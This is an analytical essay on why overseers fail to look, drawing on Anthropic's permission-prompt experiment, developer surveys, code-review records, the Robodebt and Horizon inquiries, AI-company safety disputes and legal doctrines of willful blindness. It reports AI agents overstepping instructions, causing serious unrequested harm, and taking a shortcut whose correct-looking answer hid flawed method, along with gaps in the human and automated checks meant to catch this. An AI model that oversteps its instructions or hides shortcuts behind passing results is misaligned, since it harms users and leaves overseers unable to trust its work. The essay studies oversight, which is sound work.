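Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether users would notice a command they clearly ought to refuse. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

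Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated checker, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue within the session may explain this drop, but it can explain only a small part of the misses. If the testers had kept refusing 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874. Most testers were already approving dangerous commands near the start, perhaps from a habit formed in earlier work. Some of the drop may not be due to fatigue, if the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts.

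There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the rate at which programmers protect their own systems. Anthropic published the figure to justify making the checker the default for many users that month. The testers worked in an environment that the company had set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Approving a risky command there may have been sensible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82.2% of 107 surveyed practitioners were more willing to grant permission when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment.

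The comparison also makes any checker that blocks too much look better than it is. This is less of a concern for the version described in Anthropic's earlier post, which blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic conceded that for people who check every action carefully, the switch is "arguably a regression". In an independent commentary on the test, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the checker let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

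Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Like the choosers in Exley and Kessler's control condition, the testers had little reason to want an excuse. They had no launch to protect and could refuse the command with one click, yet about 86% approved it. An employer should therefore expect many careless approvals from people who have nothing to gain by not knowing.

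### Switching the prompts off

Reflex can't explain why some users turn the prompts off, since that takes a deliberate choice. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. A rule can be narrow, such as permission to run a tool that formats code. But 5% had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed anything that runs through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If both figures are shares of all active users, which Anthropic's post leaves unclear, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

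Of all Anthropic's figures, these best fit willful ignorance, because the users arranged in advance not to see what the agent was about to do, but convenience explains them at least as well. Anthropic says that many users set up broad rules "for convenience". In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner said that approving each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

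*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about how agents handle files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. According to the paper, these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. This was not willful ignorance, because they knew about the risk.

Some users who stop approving each action still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users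 also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who didn't want to know what the agent was doing would be unlikely to watch it closely enough to interrupt.

Programmers who work on their own files also gain little from an excuse, since they bear the loss themselves if the agent deletes something. An excuse is more useful at work, where the damage falls on an employer or its customers. If the wish for an excuse were a major cause of unread prompts, one might expect people to read prompts less often at work than at home. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because respondents may have given the answer an employer would like to hear.

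### What programmers report about their own checking

Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In interviews, people attributed their inattention to familiarity, the number of requests, and the safety of working in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do limited damage. People are unlikely to volunteer that they preferred not to know, so interviews are a poor way to detect willful ignorance.

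More than three-quarters of the same people said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Someone with limited attention should check this way, whereas someone avoiding looking in order to keep an excuse would be expected to look less closely at the requests most likely to cause trouble.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing an agent's code didn't carry over to approving its actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer can read every line of the finished code without learning that the agent read a file of passwords while writing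 it.

Wu and colleagues found that among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This result is harder to attribute to ignorance of the risks. The gap remained when they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

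If misplaced trust were the main cause, people who had heard of incidents should have checked more. Willful ignorance would fit the result, since a person who expects trouble has more reason to avoid looking. Candour would also fit, since someone willing to tell researchers about worrying practices, which could include their own, may also be more willing to admit to careless approvals. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether they changed their habits after hearing of an incident.

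Workload is a more likely cause for most of them. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 63% found at least five of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

### Records of code review

Reviewers also check finished code before it becomes part of a project. Programmers call a proposed change a pull request, and the website GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them.

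In projects where both AI agents and people had submitted changes, people reviewed the agents' code about as often as other people's, which doesn't support the idea that they look away from AI-written code in particular. At least one person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. Other AI tools also did much of the reviewing. When their reviews are included, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review.

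In those reviews, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Excluding these and other commands to automated systems, people wrote about 0.4 comments per pull request for agents and 0.7 for people. Courtesy probably explains some of the difference, because the remaining comments include thanks and "looks good to me", which people have less reason to write to a machine.

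Other records suggest that people work harder on AI-written code once they engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer attention, or only that the code needed more fixing.

AI-written code is harder to review closely when there is a lot of it and when it looks polished. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects what practitioners have written about this. One says that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint is skimming and not reading. A sprint often lasts two weeks, so that would be about 20 pull requests per working day. Others say that tidy, professional-looking code lowers their guard, so they approve it faster. Both can happen even when reviewers aren't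 avoiding bad news.

### Watching people work with agents

Surveys and logs don't show what a reviewer would have found by looking further. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether AI agents could do ordinary lab work. The team gave the agents tasks and examined their answers and the records of their steps afterwards, rather than watching them live.

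In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

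This team had good reason to look, because its job was to find failures and no launch depended on a passing result. A reviewer with a deadline would see a correct answer and could stop there in good conscience. She might be avoiding the record of the agent's steps because she suspects a shortcut, but she might just as well not know there is anything to find.

The length of the records discourages people from reading them. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two city names, and checking it would take about half an hour of reading.

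A quick check can help, but it misses some faults. To see whether an agent had read a fly's leg movements correctly, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. However, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

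Even people who examine an agent's steps often miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to complete tasks with an agent whose actions they could follow on screen. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers later tested a new display on another 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A missed error is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer didn't check the work.

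### What an employer can learn from logs

A log can record that a prompt appeared, what the user answered and how long she took. A very quick answer is fairly good evidence that she didn't read a long request, but a slow one proves little because she may have been doing something else. Response time also doesn't show what she expected to find or what finding it would have obliged her to do.

Missing entries are even harder to interpret. A programmer may read a colleague's change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without a comment. Duma and colleagues warn that review counts are an uncertain measure of human oversight. Users who bypass the approval prompts leave no approvals to analyse, so figures such as the 97% exclude the people who most deliberately chose not to look.

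Logs are more useful if an employer can use them to compare how a reviewer handles similar commands for her own release and for a colleague's on the same afternoon, as in the test suggested earlier for the bank manager. If she checks her own less closely, familiarity with the project might explain it, so the employer would also need to know whether the gap widens when a refusal would delay her release. Comparing quiet weeks with a deadline week would be less useful, because a deadline gives her more reason to avoid finding a fault but also less time to read.

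The same approach should work for clinicians reviewing alerts or benefits officers reviewing cases, though programmers' approval rates may not predict theirs well. It requires records, and only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

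## Inquiries into officials and companies that did not ask

An approver who decides not to order a test often leaves no record of that decision, whereas a programmer's approval of a coding agent's command is logged. Experiments rarely include such approvers. Public inquiries sometimes can examine what they did, because inquiries can demand emails and question witnesses on oath about who knew what. Two inquiries, in Australia and the United Kingdom, examined automated systems that wrongly told thousands of people they owed money. Both systems predate today's AI. One spread annual incomes evenly over the year, and the other kept post office accounts. But the people in charge of each system had reasons to doubt it and could have had it checked.

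Inquiries give a distorted picture, because governments usually set them up only after something has gone badly wrong. An official who skips legal advice on a scheme that turns out to be lawful never has to explain why. Inquiries can therefore show how people in an organisation avoid finding something out, but not how often they do it or how often it does no harm. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

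### Robodebt and the legal advice nobody ordered

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the tax figure evenly over the period, and the department demanded repayment for any fortnight when that average was too high for the benefit paid. A person who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and received benefits in the second could appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work.

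The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. These figures come from the report of a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, as excerpted by the campaign group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated them again. The latter's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes much of the same evidence but often draws different conclusions about motive.

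Officials could have asked whether averaging was lawful. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law, and in 2014 it had received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 its minister, Scott Morrison, authorised work on the scheme after reading a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee a month later didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. According to the anti-corruption body, a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. This was deception rather than willful ignorance, but it left several senior people with a discrepancy they could have asked about.

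The best-documented decision not to ask came two years later. By January 2017 the press was questioning the scheme's legality, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an investigation. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice. By the time his request reached the department's lawyers, they thought he wanted a paper explaining the scheme's legal basis rather than a check on whether it had one. One lawyer's draft still recommended getting an outside opinion, but a colleague's later version was more confident and left the recommendation out.

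On Saturday 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, emailed the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, about a possible class action. Golightly wanted advice quickly but doubted they needed a formal outside opinion yet. She wanted to be ready "but not scare the horses". Musolino replied that she didn't think anyone had obtained legal advice on the whole process, and that the department could consider getting it. On Monday she recommended getting the advice if the department wanted assurance, and listed seven possible legal issues, including whether averaging was lawful when there was no other information about a person's income. She sent this email to Jonathan Hutson, the deputy secretary who oversaw the legal division, but not to Golightly. The department never ordered the advice.

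Musolino later said that Golightly was probably worried about the minister. Golightly had assured the minister that the scheme was lawful, and the minister might have taken a full legal review as a sign of doubt. In the earlier blame example, an approver who reads a report loses only effort unless the report reveals a fault. But Golightly could have lost credibility by ordering the review, even if the lawyers had then approved the scheme. An approver who orders an extra safety test shortly before a launch may face the same problem.

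The lawyers sought an outside opinion only if the part of the department that ran a programme asked for one. The lawyer who had drafted the original recommendation thought his branch was waiting for that part of the department to decide whether to ask. A legal check therefore depended on a request from the official who had the most to lose by making it.

### Advice that stayed in draft

SBS reports that in 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services draft advice that the method of calculating debts was legally problematic. Nobody finalised the advice, and according to Lawyers Weekly, the head of the department said she did not learn of it until November 2019. One of the department's principal lawyers told the Royal Commission that officials treated unfinalised draft advice as not having been given. She said she had seen this happen many times, and Holmes said she was "appalled".

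This arrangement is more elaborate than the bank manager's unopened file, because somebody in Social Services had received the bad news, yet the department could carry on as if it had no advice at all. The lawyer's remark that drafts were often left unfinished suggests that most of them never came before an inquiry. Some were probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a change of plan or a wish to save the fee.

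The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, departments either finalise it or record why they decided not to. It also recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Officials could still choose not to get a final opinion, but they would have to record that choice under their own names.

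In February 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. The contract was worth nearly $1 million and included a written final report. PwC presented slides to the minister in May but never delivered the report, although it had a late draft. The New Daily (2023) reports that Holmes suspected the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink" to bury it.

The Royal Commission considered the draft far more critical than the slides, but the anti-corruption body accepted the evidence of a manager who had read both and thought them equally critical. It concluded that officials feared a leak or a freedom-of-information request, and that the slides were safer from both because they were attached to confidential cabinet papers. If that is right, the officials already knew what PwC had found and were keeping it from the public. That would be secrecy rather than willful ignorance,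 although the report would be missing in either case.

The Ombudsman's investigation should have settled whether the scheme was legal but, according to the anti-corruption body, Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The acting Ombudsman's staff still had doubts, but he told the Royal Commission that they "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", according to The Canberra Times. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme was consistent with the law.

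Musolino then took the Ombudsman's report as a sign that the issue had been resolved. The report included a letter from the head of Social Services vouching for the scheme, which she assumed had legal support. Human Services was therefore relying on the Ombudsman and Social Services, while the Ombudsman was relying partly on Social Services. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

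### Why the two investigations disagreed about motive

The Royal Commission found that Musolino knew executives didn't want outside advice, and so did not tell them they needed it. The anti-corruption body agreed that she had probably sensed Golightly's reluctance. But it found that she wasn't dishonest, because she had recommended the review to Hutson, relied on specialist lawyers and did not believe there was a "real problem". She told investigators that she would have pushed harder if she had, though she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly.

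Her explanation is somewhat circular, since the review was how the department could have found out whether it had a real problem, but that doesn't make her willfully ignorant. She was working extremely long hours at the time, and in June 2018 she suggested inviting the Ombudsman back to confirm that the scheme was legal, which someone afraid of the answer would be unlikely to do. The anti-corruption body was also asking whether she had been dishonest, and a person can avoid an unwelcome answer without being dishonest.

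The two investigations also disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission said that he "chose not to inquire" why the proposal no longer said that legislation was needed. The anti-corruption body accepted his evidence that he had seen no real inconsistency. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and ministers worked through them in meetings of four to six hours over several weeks, mostly from summaries. The anti-corruption body added that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and that it was lawful. That is a reason to doubt that asking would have helped, but it does little to explain why he didn't ask.

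Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, also said she had missed the change. The Royal Commission thought this an extraordinary oversight for someone so experienced. The anti-corruption body pointed out that the head of Social Services had missed it too, and that Campbell ran a department of about 34,000 people with 58 proposals in that budget. How she and Morrison handled the other proposals would be better evidence. If they had asked about legal requirements for those but not for this one, workload would be a poor explanation.

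Of the people involved, Golightly comes closest to willful ignorance. She knew that critics were questioning the scheme's legality, she could have ordered a review, and she apparently decided against it to protect her earlier assurances. But she died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not give her own account, and her former colleagues had reason to blame her. She also wrote in her email that the department was calculating debts as it had for years, so she may have expected a review to find nothing wrong.

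The anti-corruption body found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people referred to it, including Musolino, Campbell and Morrison, had not. It quoted a judge in the earlier class action, who thought that when the possible explanations are a conspiracy and a mistake, "one should usually choose a stuff up".

### Horizon and the cost of an investigation

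Horizon is the accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches around 2000. Errors in the software could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

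Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew, or at the very least should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors, the Law Gazette reports. He also concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). Both remarks are from the first volume of his report, which covers compensation and the effects on victims and was not meant to apportion blame. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) lists what senior executives knew, and when, as a separate subject.

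Williams's wording covers both employees who knew about the errors and those who should have known. Those who should have known may have been avoiding the facts, trusting colleagues or simply not thinking about the errors.

One manager wrote down his reasons for not looking. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, who ran a Post Office accounting team, wrote an internal defence of Horizon that later became evidence in the inquiry. He argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He wrote that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions, and past convictions would come into question. Ismay told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him only for reasons to be confident in Horizon. The Post Office did not bring in independent investigators until 2012.

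Ismay's argument resembles Golightly's worry about scaring the horses, but the Post Office had much more to lose from discovering a fault, and each new conviction raised the stakes. An organisation that has released several AI systems based on the same safety test may have a similar reason not to re-examine the test. But Ismay also gave reasons for thinking Horizon was sound. If he found them convincing, he may have seen a review as an expensive way to confirm what he already believed.

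### How organisations divide knowledge

An organisation can fail to act on a fault that some of its members know about. *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, by Teichman, Talley and colleagues, points out that it may make sense to call a company or agency deliberately ignorant even when some of its people are not. The paper describes three ways to keep information from affecting a decision: preventing anyone from producing it, shielding the decision-maker from it, and adopting a rule that she must disregard it. All three happened in Robodebt. Human Services didn't order a legal review, the Clayton Utz draft didn't reach the head of Social Services, and officials disregarded advice that was still in draft.

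Teichman and colleagues describe plausible deniability as an arrangement in which someone acts on information that the person they work for doesn't want to have. A manager can arrange this by telling her staff to deal with problems themselves. It can also arise unplanned from an ordinary division of work, which allowed Campbell, Morrison and the lawyers each to say truthfully that the question was someone else's responsibility. Campbell told the Royal Commission that Social Services, not Human Services, was responsible for changes to the law. Morrison relied on both departments. The lawyers answered the questions they were given, and Lawyers Weekly reports that a former principal lawyer at Social Services said the culture kept them from considering "broader risks than what was explicitly asked".

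A department of 34,000 people has to divide its work, so the division alone is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stay ignorant. Stronger evidence is that good news reaches the top without the bad, because officials who were merely too busy to pass everything on would probably have left out some of the good news too. A pilot of Robodebt suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Yet the Royal Commission found that in 2016 the minister received reports of record numbers of reviews and large savings, while his briefings left out the concerns of staff.

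The minister in that example may not have been avoiding anything, since he could hardly ask about concerns he had never heard of. The people who wrote his briefings made the choice for him, perhaps because they had learned what he liked to hear. The same could happen to the bank manager. If she is visibly annoyed the first time a tester brings her a bad result, the team may send her only the word "completed" the next time, and she will no longer receive an awkward report that she could choose not to open. Whether a court would treat her or the bank as knowing about the fault is a separate question.

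### Cases among AI companies

There is less evidence about AI companies. It comes mostly from lawsuits and from journalists and former employees, who can't demand a company's emails as a royal commission can.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review new models for safety before a public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied it. After the article appeared, the company said it had looked into the matter further and confirmed that Bing had run small tests of the early version. The board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. Nobody has established why the team didn't wait. If the first denial was sincere, the people speaking for Microsoft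 did not know about the tests.

OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its May 2024 launch, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company ran the tests and had the results before the launch, so it did not refuse to look. But the planned party gave the people approving the launch another reason to hope that the tests would find no problems.

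In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, school districts suing Meta say that the company called off further research after its 2020 study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The study was about social media, not an AI model, though Meta also develops AI models. Meta says it stopped the research because the study's method was flawed. To judge that explanation, it would help to know whether Meta also stopped studies that used similar methods and produced welcome results.

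Two disputes from autumn 2026 concern what happens to findings once they are made. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and judged that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data for a related assessment, which a company trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to do. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two organisations may simply have weighed uncertain evidence differently, but outsiders can't easily tell because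 they haven't seen the redacted parts.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

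The public record doesn't settle who is right, and neither dispute establishes willful ignorance. But a company's staff may find a fault that its executives or outside evaluators never learn about. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who aren't sure which results they may share with an evaluator have good reason not to share any.

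## How the law treats people who avoid knowing

If a law punishes only people who knew of a danger, anyone who suspects one is legally safer not finding out. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Roi Yair describe this problem in *Deliberate Ignorance and the Law* and discuss three remedies. Lawmakers can treat people who avoided the truth as if they had known it, impose a duty to find out, or make the information hard to miss. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch similarly argues in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that if ignorance always excused people, they would have a clear incentive to commit their crimes in ignorance.

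### Treating people as if they had known

American courts use the term "willful blindness" for ignorance that counts as knowledge. 7Sage's edited copy of the best-known judgment, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), describes how a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car across the US border. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed a "void" but didn't investigate it. The void was a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he hadn't known about the drugs, as long as he had consciously set out to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge and that drug traffickers would otherwise exploit it as a defence.

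Four judges dissented, in an opinion by Anthony Kennedy. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide not to find out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

The Supreme Court included that condition in its own test in 2011, in Global-Tech v. SEB, a patent case published by FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a sample bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. It found that Pentalpha met both requirements, since it could see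 no reason for withholding the copying from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that how much blame it deserves may depend on a person's reasons.

The doctrine has spread well beyond drugs. Simons (2022) lists American cases about stolen property, money laundering, environmental crime and unpaid child support.

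A person can be willfully blind in law without being willfully ignorant in the sense used here for overseers. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction with commentary, notes that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant wanted a defence against prosecution. A manager who leaves a report closed out of dread might therefore be willfully blind in law. But a manager who avoids the report to keep an excuse is not willfully blind in law if she thinks a fault is merely possible.

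### Proving that an approver was willfully blind

Suppose the bank's chatbot misleads customers about their interest rates, and prosecutors accuse the bank manager, who never opened the test report, of an offence that requires knowledge, such as fraud. They would have to show that she believed a serious fault was highly probable, but she had heard only that one test went badly, and that test might have been minor. In Global-Tech, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's view that it was enough for Pentalpha to have disregarded a "known risk". An email from her colleague describing the failure would be much better evidence of what she believed than a rumour.

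Prosecutors would also have to show that she took deliberate action to avoid the truth. Pentalpha withheld a fact from its lawyer, whereas the manager did nothing. The Supreme Court said that willful blindness requires active efforts, but some of the appeals court decisions it cited use looser wording. Under one of them, ignorance is deliberate if a person had facts suggesting that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". By that standard, leaving the report closed might be enough. Under a stricter reading, prosecutors would need evidence of an active step, such as a message asking the testers to hold the report until Tuesday.

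The manager could still say she believed the chatbot was sound, or that she had been too busy to read anything. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed nothing was wrong, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". A log showing that she read every other report that Friday would weaken the claim that she was too busy, but it wouldn't prove what she believed about the chatbot.

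Elaborate avoidance therefore meets the two-part test more easily than simple avoidance does. The test also seems to require more suspicion than ordinary observers did in the fertilizer experiments.

### Rules that don't depend on what the overseer believed

*The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) describes two other ways prosecutors get around the problem of proof, and reports that they are using both increasingly often. One is the "collective knowledge" doctrine, under which a court adds together what a company's employees know. If a tester at the bank knows about the fault and the manager knows about the launch, the bank may count as knowing that it launched a faulty product. Where courts accept the doctrine, a company gains less by keeping bad news in a separate department, though the doctrine doesn't make the manager herself guilty.

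Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, executives can go to jail for some offences even if they didn't know of any wrongdoing. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but they didn't have to show that he intended it. A person who approves the launch of an AI system has that kind of authority over it. However, the doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and other public-welfare offences, and there is no general equivalent for AI.

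Constructive knowledge, which is more common in civil law, lets a court treat people as if they knew what they should have found out. A shop may be liable for a spill that no employee noticed if it was on the floor long enough that someone should have seen it. A claimant suing the bank manager could argue that the report was in her inbox and that reading it was her job, without having to prove what she suspected.

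This makes the case much easier to prove, but it also treats an exhausted manager the same as an evasive one. It works less well if the manager never ordered the test, because the claimant would have to show that a reasonable bank would have run it and what it would probably have found.

Strict liability makes the bank pay for the harm whatever it knew or should have known, but a company can still gain from ignorance. Wagner (2024) points out in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products, because the people they harm need that research to allege causation. A customer misled by the chatbot may have a transcript as evidence, but an applicant whom an AI marked down for being a woman probably can't show it unless somebody has tested the AI for bias, and the bank is best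 placed to do that.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create strict liability. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The bank could not blame its chatbot for acting on its own, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect the fault. The unread report would then count against the bank, because courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

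### Directors' duty to stay informed

All these rules apply after something has gone wrong. A duty to find out can apply earlier, and a person can breach it without knowing of any particular fault.

The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have imposed a duty of oversight on company directors since the Caremark case of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, so a board can't safely avoid having to act on warnings by arranging never to receive any. Directors also breach it if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings.

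In 2015, three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received reports of contamination but that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue, although the company had followed many government food-safety rules. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of learning about it. The board of a company whose main product is an AI system would be in a similar position.

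Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to prove bad faith, not just poor supervision. A board that receives a thin quarterly summary of AI test results has a reporting system, even if the summary leaves out most of the bad news. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, not to customers a product harms. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to corporate officers within their own areas of responsibility, in a case about McDonald's former head of human resources. The bank manager may not be senior enough to count as an officer, but her boss might be.

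### The AI Act's duties to oversee

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the work of individual overseers. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, but it does not address people who would prefer not to know.

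Article 14 mostly enables overseers to look but doesn't require them to. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

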